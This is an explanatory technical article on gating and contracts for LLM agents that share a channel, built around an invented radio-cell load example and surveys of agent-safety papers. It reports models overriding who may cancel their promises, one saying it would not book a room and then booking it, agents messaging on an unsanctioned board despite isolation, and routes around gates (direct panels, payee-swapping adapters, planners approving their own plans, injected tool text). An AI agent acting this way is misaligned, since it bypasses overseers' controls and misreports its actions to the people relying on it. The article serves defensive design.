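# Contracts that limit what LLM agents may commit to on a shared channel

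## What it means for an LLM agent to commit a plan, and what a contract adds

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model takes instructions from people, plans over several steps and acts through software tools or physical equipment. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, stress that this creates a feedback loop, because the agent's plans change the world and therefore what the agent observes next. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that language-model agents commonly act by sending commands to tools, such as a software interface that returns the weather.

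An agent's planner is the LLM component that proposes plans or actions. A separate component, the executor, carries out approved actions. A shared channel is a log, message bus or control interface that several agents or components write to and others read or depend on. To commit a plan is to release it so that the executor may run it and others may rely on it. A contract is a checkable statement of what must hold before and after a commitment, and of what follows if it does not hold. The gate is the mechanism that applies the contract and approves, holds or rejects each proposal.

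### A plan for two radio cells

In an invented example, a mobile network has two radio cells, A and B. Cell B carries 70 units of load and has a limit of 95. An energy-saving agent proposes to put cell A to sleep and move its 20 units to B, which would bring B to 90. A second agent can move 10 units onto B through the same channel, which on its own would bring B to 80. Either move alone is safe, but together they would bring B to 100, five units over its limit, even though neither agent made an arithmetic mistake.

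While the first agent's plan is only a proposal, the clash does no harm, because drafting doesn't change the network. The planner can discard the move, draft another with 15 units, or wait for a newer load reading. Early AI researchers valued this freedom. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, recalls the "least-commitment planning" of the 1970s, in which a planner keeps as many options open as it can for as long as it can. That works well for an agent acting alone, but an agent with neighbours has a reason to close some options, because the neighbours can only plan around what it has settled.

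An agent commits to a plan when it releases the plan on the channel. The executor may then start moving load, and the second agent has grounds to treat 20 of B's 25 spare units as taken. If the second agent responds by sending its own 10 units to a more distant cell, and the first agent then drops its plan without telling anyone, the second agent will have made the detour for nothing. If the first agent instead moves 25 units after announcing 20, anyone who was counting on the last five will overload B. The release is therefore the step to guard, and it comes after the LLM has produced its text and before cell A goes quiet.

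A released plan usually has to hold for some time, which affects what it should contain. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) describes an LLM planner for a driving simulator. The simulator takes one primitive action at each step, but the future that the LLM selects, such as keeping speed or changing to the left lane, has to hold over several steps. The design therefore attaches to each selected future a time horizon, conditions under which it stays valid, conditions that abort it, and a fallback action. A plan for cell A would similarly need to specify how long A sleeps, how B's load may change in the meantime, and what happens if B fails.

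### Where the two ideas come from

"Contract" in this sense is a term from software engineering. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy or unpaid. A program routine can likewise have a precondition that the caller must meet and a postcondition that the routine must then deliver. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine.

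Engineers of cars, aircraft and other systems with many suppliers extended the idea from single routines to whole components. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines a contract as a set of assumptions about how the environment will use a component, plus the guarantees the component provides under such use. For the move from A to B, a workable assumption is that B carries at most 75 units when the move begins and that nobody else adds load before it ends. If both hold, the agent must guarantee that B stays at or below 95.

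People forget to write down the second half of that assumption. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that designers routinely rely on hidden assumptions about the rest of the system, and that a contract forces them to make these explicit. It lists missing information about interference through shared resources among the gaps that repeatedly cause trouble between suppliers. It also points out that simple preconditions and postconditions suit sequential programs, but that concurrent programs can interfere with each other's variables. Cell B's load is such a shared variable, and the second agent's 10 units are the interference. A contract adds a checkable division of responsibility between a component and its surroundings.

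In research on cooperating agents, *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) defines a commitment as a pledge to undertake a course of action, and a convention as a rule about when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. Pledges make an agent predictable enough for others to plan around. Pledging an activity also reserves the resources it will consume, which is why cell B's spare capacity shrinks at release, before any load has moved.

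Jennings wanted commitments to be stable but not irrevocable, because an agent that constantly reconsiders spends its time deliberating, while one that never does may keep pursuing something that is no longer useful. He cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than cautious ones, but adds that a more sophisticated convention is worthwhile when the environment changes quickly and unpredictably. Cell loads can change quickly, and the longer an agent waits between pledging and acting, the more likely it is that something has changed.

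Singh treats a commitment as a public relation between a debtor, who has to bring something about, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. The debtor can cancel the commitment, which may have consequences for the debtor, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. The commitment doesn't depend on what the debtor privately wants or believes. In Singh's example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a commitment to every passenger, even though it cannot have the goal of seating them all. This view is convenient for LLM agents because nobody has to settle whether a language model really intends anything. If a plan is on the channel under an agent's name, the agent is committed to it. The agent tradition adds the creditor, who relies on the commitment and so has a stake in how it ends.

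Neither idea transfers to LLM agents without adjustment. Meyer opposed redundant checks. He thought a routine should not test a condition that the contract assigns to its caller, and he left programmers to choose whether to check assertions while the program runs. A violated assertion was always a bug to be found and fixed. This approach is reasonable when the caller is code that a person can inspect and correct. An LLM planner will sometimes break the precondition however well its instructions are written, so the gate has to check every proposal. Failed checks are then normal, and the contract needs to specify a fallback, which is the action to take when a check fails.

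Singh would object to the gate itself. He calls it "regimentation" when an engineer builds agents so that they cannot violate their commitments, and he thinks this misunderstands the purpose of commitments, which is to support dealings between parties that no single engineer controls. He allows that regimentation can be appropriate in a cooperative system that one engineer builds from one point of view. A network operator who owns both agents and both cells is close to that case. If the two agents belonged to different companies, a gate could still block a bad plan, but it could not make either company carry out a good one.

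### How a contract differs from a prompt, a permission and a monitor

The easiest way to protect cell B is to write "never load a cell above 95 units" into the planner's instructions. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, which proposes applying Meyer's approach to LLM agents, Bhardwaj (2026) objects that natural-language prompts have no formal meaning and no enforcement mechanism. He has a patent pending on his alternative, so readers may want independent evidence.

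*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in 1,440 scripted episodes of workplace chat. In each episode, the assistant promised one team member to do something later, such as book a room, and in most of them somebody then tried to cancel. The episodes ran with and without a policy paragraph in which the operator set out who may cancel a request. Without the policy, the larger Qwen3.8-27B dropped promises at the request of someone with no right to cancel them in 64% of runs, compared with 21% with it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B often made the opposite error, carrying out a promise after a legitimate cancellation, and the policy hardly changed how often this happened (67% without, 62% with). For gpt-6-luna, the policy raised the rate of this second error from 21% to 49%. In the transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the cancellation, wrote that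 it would not book the room, and booked it a few turns later.

The percentages from room bookings in a scripted chat will not carry over to radio cells, because the settings are too different. But the variation between models does matter to anyone building a gate. The same sentence in a prompt can repair one planner, leave another unchanged and make a third worse, and only testing a planner shows which will happen. An instruction also cannot supply current facts. A planner that has the limit of 95 still needs B's current level, which is 90 and not 70.

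A gate sits outside the model. Chan and colleagues compare changes to the agent with driver training, and external infrastructure with traffic lights and roundabouts. They regard the two as complementary, which seems right because a better prompt means fewer rejected proposals, but the protection should not depend on the prompt. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks according to plans from GPT-4. A separate program approves a plan only if the plan follows the rules of the domain and reaches the goal, so the robot executes only valid plans, however often GPT-4 proposes invalid ones. This works as long as the program never approves a plan that fails either condition and the rules accurately describe the real blocks.

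An access permission is also outside the model, and it too leaves cell B exposed. Permissions determine who may use which controls, but both agents in the example are authorised to move load onto B, and together they overload it. Bensalem and colleagues attribute this gap to when information becomes available. A system can check the user's authority and the organisation's policies before it observes the world, but it needs an estimate of current conditions to check whether the plan suits them. They describe a care robot instructed to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A caregiver with the right authority issued the request and the plan violates no policy, but Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so a later check blocks that part of the plan. Their position paper sketches an architecture without testing it, and its larger claim, that safe agents need at least three such layers, goes well beyond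 what the cell example requires. The smaller point about timing is hard to dispute. A contract may well include a permission clause alongside its clauses about load.

A monitor that reports after the fact would show B at 100 units and raise an alarm, which helps explain what went wrong but comes too late for the people whose calls have just dropped. Other monitors act earlier. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* describes runtime monitors that hand control to a fallback as the system nears a violation, and notes that the switch must come early enough for the fallback to work. For cell B, that means waking cell A before the load passes 95, which is only possible if A wakes quickly. The same paper describes filters, which change an action at the point of execution and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. With B at 90, a filter could cut the second agent's move from 10 units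 to 5. Monitors and filters are both worth having behind a gate, but only the gate acts before anyone else has started to rely on the plan.

### One plan from proposal to record

In the cell network, a single pass through the gate goes like this.

1. The energy-saving agent's planner proposes to put A to sleep and move 20 units to B. The proposal goes to the gate. It is not yet on the shared channel, and the executor cannot act on it.
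2. The gate checks the proposal against the contract. It reads B's load, adds 20 to 70, and compares 90 with the limit of 95. Real loads fluctuate, so a practical gate would also estimate the chance that B exceeds 95 while A sleeps, and compare that estimate with a risk threshold, the highest estimated risk at which it still approves a commitment.
3. If every condition holds, the gate approves. If not, it starts the fallback, which might be to fetch a newer reading, to leave A awake, or to put the question to an engineer. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) has a gate of this type for robots, with fixed rules that lead to one of three outcomes: execute the plan, ask for clarification, or reject it.
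4. The gate releases the approved plan on the shared channel. This is the commitment. If B's load has changed since step 2, the gate is releasing a stale approval, one that rests on a state which no longer exists.
5. The gate records the proposal, the reading it used, the decision, and the name of anyone who approved it by hand.

Chan and colleagues value the record partly for accountability, since a stored approval makes it easier to establish who was responsible for an action that harmed someone. The gate also needs the record to check the next plan. Suppose the second agent proposes its 10 units a moment after the release, before any load has left cell A. The meter on B still reads 70. A gate that uses only the meter computes 80 and approves the plan, and a few minutes later B is at 100. A gate that also uses its own record adds the 20 units already approved, computes 100, and rejects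 the second plan.

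## Making the shared channel the only route to action

The gate could reject the second agent's 10 units only because the agent had to submit them. If that agent also has a password for cell B's own control panel, it can move the load there directly. B then goes to 100 while the gate's record still shows 90, even though every check the gate ran was correct. A builder therefore has to place the commit point so that no load can move without passing through it, which depends less on the gate than on how the system around it is connected.

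### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that no action can take effect without passing the gate. The idea comes from the reference monitor, a small part of a computer system that allows or denies every attempt by a person or program to use a file or other resource. The concept goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a reference monitor for the tool calls of LLM agents and lists the three classical properties. The monitor must mediate every call. The agent must not be able to tamper with it, so it runs in a separate process from the LLM. Engineers must be able to verify it, so it consists of a few deterministic layers that they can test one at a time. The monitor provides complete mediation only if it is deployed as the sole connection between the LLM and the tools.

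Mediation also has to happen before an action takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, and evaluates them before they run, so a denied operation never happens.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the default paths in common software for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all of them leave it to the integrating engineer to decide whether a tool call is authorised. In its demonstration on a mock payment system, an unguarded framework makes an unauthorised payout, while a check at the tool-call boundary blocks the same call.

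Even monitoring every tool call may not be enough for an agent that can run its own code, because the monitor checks only the actions that the agent declares, as *Kairos* (2026) points out. An agent might declare "run this script", and the script might move 10 units onto cell B. *Kairos* instead puts its monitor where all input and output crosses the boundary of an isolated environment, so coverage doesn't depend on which interface the agent uses.

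It helps to define the boundary by effects. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, point out that email, a web request, a browser, a command shell and a remote agent can all send the same data out of a company. They conclude that mediation has to cover every route to an effect, not just one tool name. Similarly, an agent could move load to cell B by using the transfer command, lowering A's transmit power so that phones switch to B, or changing the rule for handing calls over. A gate on the transfer command alone would miss the other two routes.

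In the simplest arrangement, the two cells accept commands only from the executor, and the executor acts only on approvals it reads from the shared channel. Writing the approval is then the commit point.

### A typed log with separate roles

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, builds an agent around a channel of this kind. The channel is an append-only log, so components can add entries but not change old ones. Every entry has a type, and the log enforces permissions by type, so a component might be allowed to append only votes. LogAct calls the planner the driver, and splits the gate into voters, which judge proposals, and a decider, which counts the votes. With the radio cells, one cycle would go as follows.

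1. The driver reads the task from the log and sends it to the LLM. It appends the LLM's output, together with an intention: put A to sleep and move 20 units to B.
2. Each voter reads the intention and appends a vote.
3. The decider reads the votes, applies the voting policy in force, and appends either a commit or an abort.
4. The executor reads a commit, carries out the action and appends the result. After an abort it does nothing. In both cases the driver reads the outcome and plans the next step.

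| Entry | Who appends it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail (tasks and messages) | People and other agents | Driver |
| Inference output | Driver | Driver, optionally voters |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, optionally voters |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | All components |

Here the proposal does go on the log before approval. This is harmless as long as the other agents base their plans on commits and ignore intentions.

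The voting policy is an entry on the log. It can require one vote, approval from either of two kinds of voter, or approval from both. It can also let every intention through without a vote, a setting that Balakrishnan and colleagues used in their crash-recovery experiment.

The design separates the components because the executor runs whatever code the LLM has written. If a voter wrongly approves a harmful intention, the damage may be limited to the environment, and the log will still record it accurately. A worse case is approved code that alters the executor, because the logged results may then be false. For example, the log might show 20 units moved when the executor moved 25. In the worst case, the code might rewrite the voters or forge their votes, and every later intention would pass. To prevent this, the executor runs on separate infrastructure under its own identity, with no access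 to the voters or the decider. The executor could still report false results, so an operator would still want to compare the log with an independent reading of B's load.

Crash recovery can easily leave a second route open, since repair scripts often run with wide permissions. When LogAct's executor restarts halfway through a job, it appends a special result instead of starting repairs itself. The driver then prompts the LLM for steps to inspect and fix the situation, and the repair steps go to the voters like any other intention.

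### What the AgentDojo test found

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks for a user and sometimes reads text containing an attacker's instructions. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran it with an older planner, an unnamed 2024 model they call Target. Without a defence, Target completed 81.4% of the tasks without an attack (its benign utility), and 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. A voter with fixed rules cut attack success to 1.4%, but it blocked so much legitimate work that benign utility fell to 49.5%.

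They then added an LLM as a second voter, and the decider committed an action if either the rules or the LLM approved it. Benign utility recovered to 78.4%, three percentage points below the undefended agent's, and attack success stayed at 1.4%. The average time per task rose from 6.7 to 12.2 seconds.

The attacks that still succeeded used only an exchange of text and took no action on the environment, so there was no intention for the voters to block. The equivalent in the cell network would be a planner wrongly telling an engineer that B has plenty of room, and the engineer then moving the load by hand. If people act on what an agent tells them, its messages need a gate too.

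The low attack rate of 1.4% is weak evidence about attacks the rules were not written for, because an LLM helped write the rules after looking at Target's own runs on the benchmark. A newer model had no successful attacks and 91.8% utility without any voters, though Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect it may have been exposed to the benchmark before. The tests also ran the driver and the executor in the same process, so they did not cover the full separation the design requires.

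LogAct mainly studies one agent per log. Its basic safety argument assumes that nothing else changes the environment. A relaxed version allows outside changes but guarantees only that the agent itself never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. One experiment ran six agents on a shared programming job, with a supervisor reading all their logs. They finished 17% more files with 41% fewer tokens, but this was a test of efficiency. If the two radio agents had separate logs, each log could show a correct approval while B went to 100. The agents need a common log, or a gate that reads both logs, and even then one agent's change can make another's approval out of date.

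### How two agents make one commitment

So far the other agents have only had to stay out of the way, but some plans need another agent to do part of the work. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan et al., 2026) studies this with pairs of agents in Minecraft. In its running example, one agent can see an order for a crafting table, and only its partner can see which of the two has to build it. If the partner has to build it, the first agent should hand over planks. Otherwise, the first agent should build the table and hand that over.

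A GenCoord proposal lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it asks its partner to take afterwards. The partner answers with the steps it would carry out. A fixed program then compares the two messages and forms a commitment only if the partner's steps match the request, both sides agree on the details of the handover, and no step ends up waiting for itself. Neither message is binding on its own. In a variant with feedback, the partner can also reject the request or make a counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the sender has to draft a new proposal.

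The two sides then owe different things. Zhu and colleagues use a notation from Singh's line of work, in which C(debtor, creditor, p, q) means that the debtor owes the creditor the outcome q once p holds. With H for verified receipt of the goods and T for the final result, the commitment consists of

- C(sender, receiver, true, H): the sender owes the delivery unconditionally
- C(receiver, sender, H, T): the receiver owes the remaining work once it has the goods.

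To verify delivery, the software checks the receiver's inventory for the planks after the handover instead of relying on the sender's message. It records the receipt as an event because building the table uses up the planks, so they would be missing from a later inventory check. At the end, it checks that the table is in the right chest. In the radio cell example, the second agent might promise to send its 10 units to a more distant cell once B's meter confirms that the 20 have arrived, with no obligation to send them before then.

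In the main comparison, both agents ran a small local model with 0.8 billion parameters. They completed all 128 groups of tasks whether they used GenCoord's compact notation, JSON (a common structured data format) or free-form messages. The median time to reach a commitment was 2.27 seconds with the compact notation, 7.07 with JSON and 7.13 with free-form messages. JSON carried the same fields as the compact notation but was barely faster than free-form messages, so the time saved came almost entirely from writing less. With a larger hosted model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the compact protocol completed 768 of 768 trials and dialogue completed 766, but dialogue used 2.8 times as many output tokens. Agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded in 98.1% of trials on kinds of task held out from training, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed one step at a time.

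Agents can keep a commitment perfectly and still fail the task, which is the more useful finding for anyone building a gate. Zhu and colleagues replaced the partner's feedback with a legitimate answer that did not fit the task. In 480 trials the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but no trial met the original task. In another set of runs, 2,198 failures came after a commitment had formed, and in 2,181 of these the agents had faithfully carried out the wrong assignment. Checking delivery establishes only whether the agents did what they agreed to do, so somebody also has to check the agreement itself. GenCoord's matching program would not detect that two agents had agreed on a plan that overloaded a third party's cell.

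The experiments covered two agents with reliable messaging, in worlds that did not change by themselves. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the overhead of revising a long commitment when conditions change, and that overhead would matter a good deal for cell loads.

### Who may release an agent from a promise

A commitment that others rely on needs a rule for ending it. In their study of promises in scripted workplace chats, Wei and colleagues give the power to end a promise to the creditor (the person it was made to), anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. This power, which they call standing, depends on a person's relation to the particular promise and not on rank, so by default a manager cannot cancel what the assistant promised to a member of the manager's team.

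If a colleague reports that Alice no longer needs the room, the assistant should ask Alice. If someone claims that the room is closed, the assistant should check, since anyone may supply a fact. If Alice has cancelled and a bystander then says to go ahead, the promise stays cancelled. Without a written policy, five of the six models acted on the bystander's word in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%. However, gpt-6.1-sol wrongly dropped a promise after a peer's direct cancellation in 83% of runs.

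Records of promises help only if they show which ones have been released. When Wei and colleagues gave four models a note listing each open promise and who it was owed to, but not whether anyone had released it, three of the models carried out cancelled promises more often. Gemma-4-12B's rate rose from 53% to 74%, but was 32% when the note also recorded releases. The rate fell to 4% when the model kept its own ledger of each promise's status and who had changed it.

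But without a policy on who may release a promise, the models also recorded invalid cancellations in their self-kept ledgers, entering a release by someone with no authority to grant it in 42% to 85% of runs. With the policy, gpt-6-luna made no such entries and Qwen3.8-27B made them in 1% of runs, but Llama-3.1-8B still made them in 68%. For gpt-6-luna, 83% of responses were fully correct with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

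A shared log can do part of this job instead of the model. Release could be a separate entry type that names the promise, and the log would accept it only with the credential of the creditor or an authorised delegate. LogAct has no such type because its abort comes before a commit and cannot undo one. A builder would have to add it. In the cell network, the second agent becomes a creditor of the energy-saving plan once it has rerouted its 10 units because of that plan. The first agent should not be able to drop the plan without a release from the second agent or from someone the operator has authorised.

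### The second route

All of these arrangements depend on the channel being the only route to action. The control panel in the opening example is an obvious failure. A less obvious one can occur after approval, in the software that translates a plan into commands. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, give the example of a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant under a short alias, which an adapter then replaces with an account number. If the adapter inserts an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature is valid and the tool name is allowed, but the money goes to the attacker. They propose that a verifier check the substitution against a signed entry from a trusted directory. In 2,560 scripted attacks on their own prototype, the complete set of checks let no harmful effect through, while the best incomplete set let through 65.6%. They present this as a test of whether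 the design works as specified, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

Agents may also find channels that nobody meant to give them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

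### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by listing every write path, meaning every way to change the protected resource. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) does this for an experimental operating system with a gate in its core. It lists 59 paths: 18 functions open to sandboxed agents, 20 registered tools and 21 lower-level system calls. Of the system calls, 8 reach the gate, 7 touch nothing that needs protection, and 6 reach protected resources without any check. Son withdrew an earlier version's claim of 123 paths, all of them mediated. The shorter list is more useful because it shows a reviewer which paths are unchecked. For cell B, the list should start from the load and work back through the transfer command, A's transmit power and the handover rule to the maintenance panel, any repair scripts and each engineer's login.

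Next, the reviewer should try to misuse each credential in the system. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes tests worth copying, for a design in which the executor accepts only a signed approval tied to one exact action. The tests call the tool directly, reach it through a different software library, reuse an old approval for a new action, and present an approval issued under an outdated policy. Fatmi reports that none of these attempts succeeded in 10,000 tries for each of the first three and 50,000 for the last. When the authorisation process timed out or someone triggered the kill switch, the system refused or deferred all 200 test requests.

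This is a vendor's test of its own product on a single workstation. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid approval, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran unapproved, which seems inconsistent with a table in which every bypass fails. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software injected. A reviewer should ask to see each of those cases.

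The remaining check is that no component can both propose and approve. With a typed log, a builder can do much of this check by reading the permissions and looking for any identity that can append intentions and also votes, commits or policy entries. LogAct reserves policy entries for administrators, yet each new driver appends one at startup to retire the previous driver. If a builder allows this by giving the driver permission for the whole policy type, the planner can switch off voting.

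Components with separate permissions may still share a weakness. In the AgentDojo test, the LLM voter was the same model as the planner, and it could approve what the fixed rules had rejected. It also read tool outputs that might contain the attacker's text, which could in principle have misled both. The permissions themselves are easier to test. The reviewer can log in with the planner's credential, append a vote for the planner's own proposal, and check whether the log rejects it.

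## Writing the contract and testing it for false entries

Separate permissions stop the planner from approving its own plan, but they don't determine which plans are acceptable. If the contract gave cell B a limit of 950 units instead of 95, every component on the log could work correctly and the gate would still approve an overload. Whoever writes a contract has to write clauses that a program can check, and then test what happens when the facts behind those clauses are wrong.

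### The contract for cells A and B

The energy-saving agent plans to put cell A to sleep and move its 20 units to cell B, which already carries 70. A full contract for this plan has seven parts.

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any plan from the energy-saving agent that puts A to sleep or moves A's load to B, whichever command it uses |
| Preconditions | At release, the snapshot of B's load is no older than 30 seconds, and the projected load on B is at most 95 units |
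| Invariants | While A sleeps, B never exceeds 95 units, and it exceeds 93 for at most three readings in a row |
| Guarantee | The agent moves no more load than it announced, and A is empty when it goes to sleep |
| Risk limit | The estimated chance that B exceeds 95 while A sleeps is at most 1% |
| Expiry | An unused approval lapses when its snapshot is 30 seconds old, and a released plan ends after one hour |
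| Fallback | Before release, leave A awake. After release, wake A and return its load |

The scope comes first because it determines which plans the gate compares with the other clauses. Like the gate's boundary, the scope is defined by effects, not command names. The second agent needs its own contract with the same limit for B but a different fallback, which is to leave its 10 units where they are.

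The preconditions have to hold at the moment of release. The snapshot's age is counted from when B's meter took the reading, because a reading that waited 25 seconds in a queue is already 25 seconds old when it reaches the gate. The projected load is the sum of the reading, any approved load that has not yet reached B, and the load in the new proposal. Once 12 of A's 20 units have moved, the meter reads 82, and only the remaining 8 units should be added as approved load. Adding all 20 would count the 12 that have arrived twice.

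An invariant must hold for as long as the plan is in force. Meeting the preconditions doesn't ensure this, because people keep making calls while A sleeps. The agent doesn't control those calls, so it guarantees only how much load it moves and whether A is empty at shutdown. The risk limit covers the calls, and its value of 1% is a placeholder until the operator has enough past cases to choose a number.

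An approval needs two expiry times. The first is the deadline for the gate to release it, which keeps stale approvals from going out. The second is when A's permission to sleep ends. Otherwise A could still be asleep in the morning rush because B was quiet at midnight.

The fallback also depends on timing. Before release, the only downside of leaving A awake is the electricity it uses. After release, A is asleep and takes time to wake, so the lower limit of 93 starts waking it before B reaches 95.

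### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

The formal structure in Agent Behavioral Contracts, the framework by Bhardwaj, divides a contract somewhat differently. It is a tuple C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R), with these elements:

- P is the set of preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts.
- I_hard and I_soft are invariants, conditions on the state at every step.
- G_hard and G_soft are governance rules, conditions on every action, such as a spending limit or a ban on a tool.
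- R is the recovery mechanism, which assigns a short sequence of corrective actions to a broken soft rule in a given state.

A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract. The agent may break a soft rule if it returns to compliance within a set number of steps. If R has no entry for the broken rule, the monitor reports a failed recovery and leaves the problem to a person or a supervising program.

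In the cell contract, the limit of 95 is a hard invariant, and the limit of 93 is a soft one whose recovery is waking A. The cap on announced load is a hard governance rule. Under this scheme, the 30-second freshness check should also be a governance rule, applied to every release, rather than a precondition. Bhardwaj's preconditions apply to the state in which the agent starts, and a radio agent may start once in the morning and propose plans all day, so a check at startup would not cover the later plans.

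Because an LLM's output varies between runs, Bhardwaj does not require perfect compliance. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over a session if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p, given that the preconditions held at the start. First, the agent never breaks a hard rule during the session. Second, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

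A contract with ten soft rules might set p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3. At least 99 sessions in 100 must then have no hard violations. The agent may break one soft rule at a time. If it is breaking two at step 40, it must be down to one by step 43, and it may miss such a deadline in at most one session in 100.

Small error rates add up quickly over a long session. Bhardwaj calculates that an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps will comply at all of them with probability of only 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. If recovery repairs 95% of lapses, the probability that every lapse is repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. But recovery only helps with soft rules. To respect B's limit of 95 throughout 100 steps with probability 0.99, the agent must comply with probability of about 0.9999 at each step.

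The condition on soft rules allows repeated lapses. With k = 3, an agent could break too many soft rules for three steps, comply for one, and start again, and still satisfy the definition. An author who cares how much of the night B spends above 93 should also limit that total time.

Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from a reference pattern. The proof assumes that drift D follows the equation

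dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is a constant push away from the contract, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. Under this equation, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, drift settles around an average of α/γ, so doubling the strength of the correction halves the average drift. That is sound mathematics about the equation. Whether an LLM agent drifts at a constant rate, and whether enforcement corrects it in proportion to how far it has strayed, are empirical questions that the theorem leaves open.

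The experiments covered 1,980 sessions with a simulated financial adviser. In the main experiment, seven models each ran 30 sessions with the contract in the prompt and 30 without it. Another LLM judged each answer against 12 constraints. Compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it. Compliance with soft rules was lower with the contract, at 82.9% compared with 98.2% without it.

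Bhardwaj reports an average of 0.10 soft violations per session without the contract and 6.15 with it. He calls this a "transparency effect", in which the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. That is hard to accept, because he also reports that the same evaluator scored both sets of sessions against the same rules. Perhaps the contract text made the answers worse, or perhaps the two sets of scores are not comparable. The software logged hard violations without trying to correct them, so the experiments tested it as a monitor and not as a gate.

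The evidence on drift is also thin. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the last. Bhardwaj considers this consistent with the equation. But under that equation, average drift that starts low rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off, which is nearly the opposite. The sessions without a contract had no drift score, so the two groups cannot be compared on drift.

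Contract text in a prompt can trigger content filters. Bhardwaj found that terms such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints" triggered the cloud provider's default filter. It blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. A gate that keeps the contract out of the prompt avoids this problem.

### People, tool documentation and the user's request

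The clauses for cell B draw on several sources. A network engineer knows that B's limit is 95. The documentation describes what the transfer command does, and the operator's request sets the agent's goal for tonight.

People can judge consequences that no manual lists. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), two people labelled the risk of each tool in a registry of about 100. They considered whether an action can be undone, whether outsiders can observe it, and whether it transfers anything of value. They disagreed, for example, about a tool for updating calendar events, because moving an event can shift a legal deadline. Whenever they disagreed, they took the higher label, since a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool. Labelling is slow, and somebody has to repeat it whenever the tools change.

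Tool documentation is quicker to use. A schema gives the names and types of a tool's arguments, and software can try to infer the tool's preconditions and effects. Iyer and Babu, who have worked on such inference, warn that inferred contracts bring their own security risks. Whoever writes a tool's description can influence the inferred contract.

The third approach is to have an LLM compile the user's request into a contract. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. The agent can't know the recipient until it has searched the workspace, which may contain text planted by an attacker.

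1. An LLM reads the user's request and a frozen list of tools, and drafts a contract. It has no access to the workspace yet.
2. A program with fixed rules checks the draft and accepts or rejects it.
3. The agent starts work. It may read anything it finds, but a value counts as the recipient only if it comes from the source that the contract names.
4. Before each outward action, fixed rules compare the action with the contract. Afterwards, they compare the result with what the contract required.

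TraceGrant compiles the contract before the LLM reads documents in the workspace, because a document might name a different recipient or request a second email. If the LLM drafted the contract after reading such a document, an attacker could influence the rules. The compiled contract allows one email and leaves its recipient blank. Outside content can then fill in the recipient but can't add another email.

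The contract has four sections. MAY lists the permitted actions, their targets and the number of calls. MUST lists the required steps and their order. BIND gives the permitted source of every argument that determines what an action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. VERIFY states what must be observable before a step counts as done. The static analysis in step 2 rejects a draft if

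- it refers to tools or arguments that don't exist, or gives an argument the wrong type
- its required steps depend on one another in a circle, or the agent can never reach one of them
- an argument that determines an action's target or scope has no permitted source
- its scopes, argument limits and call budgets are inconsistent
- an action has no observable result to verify.

A draft for the cell network would fail the third test if it read "move enough load to B" and gave no source for the amount.

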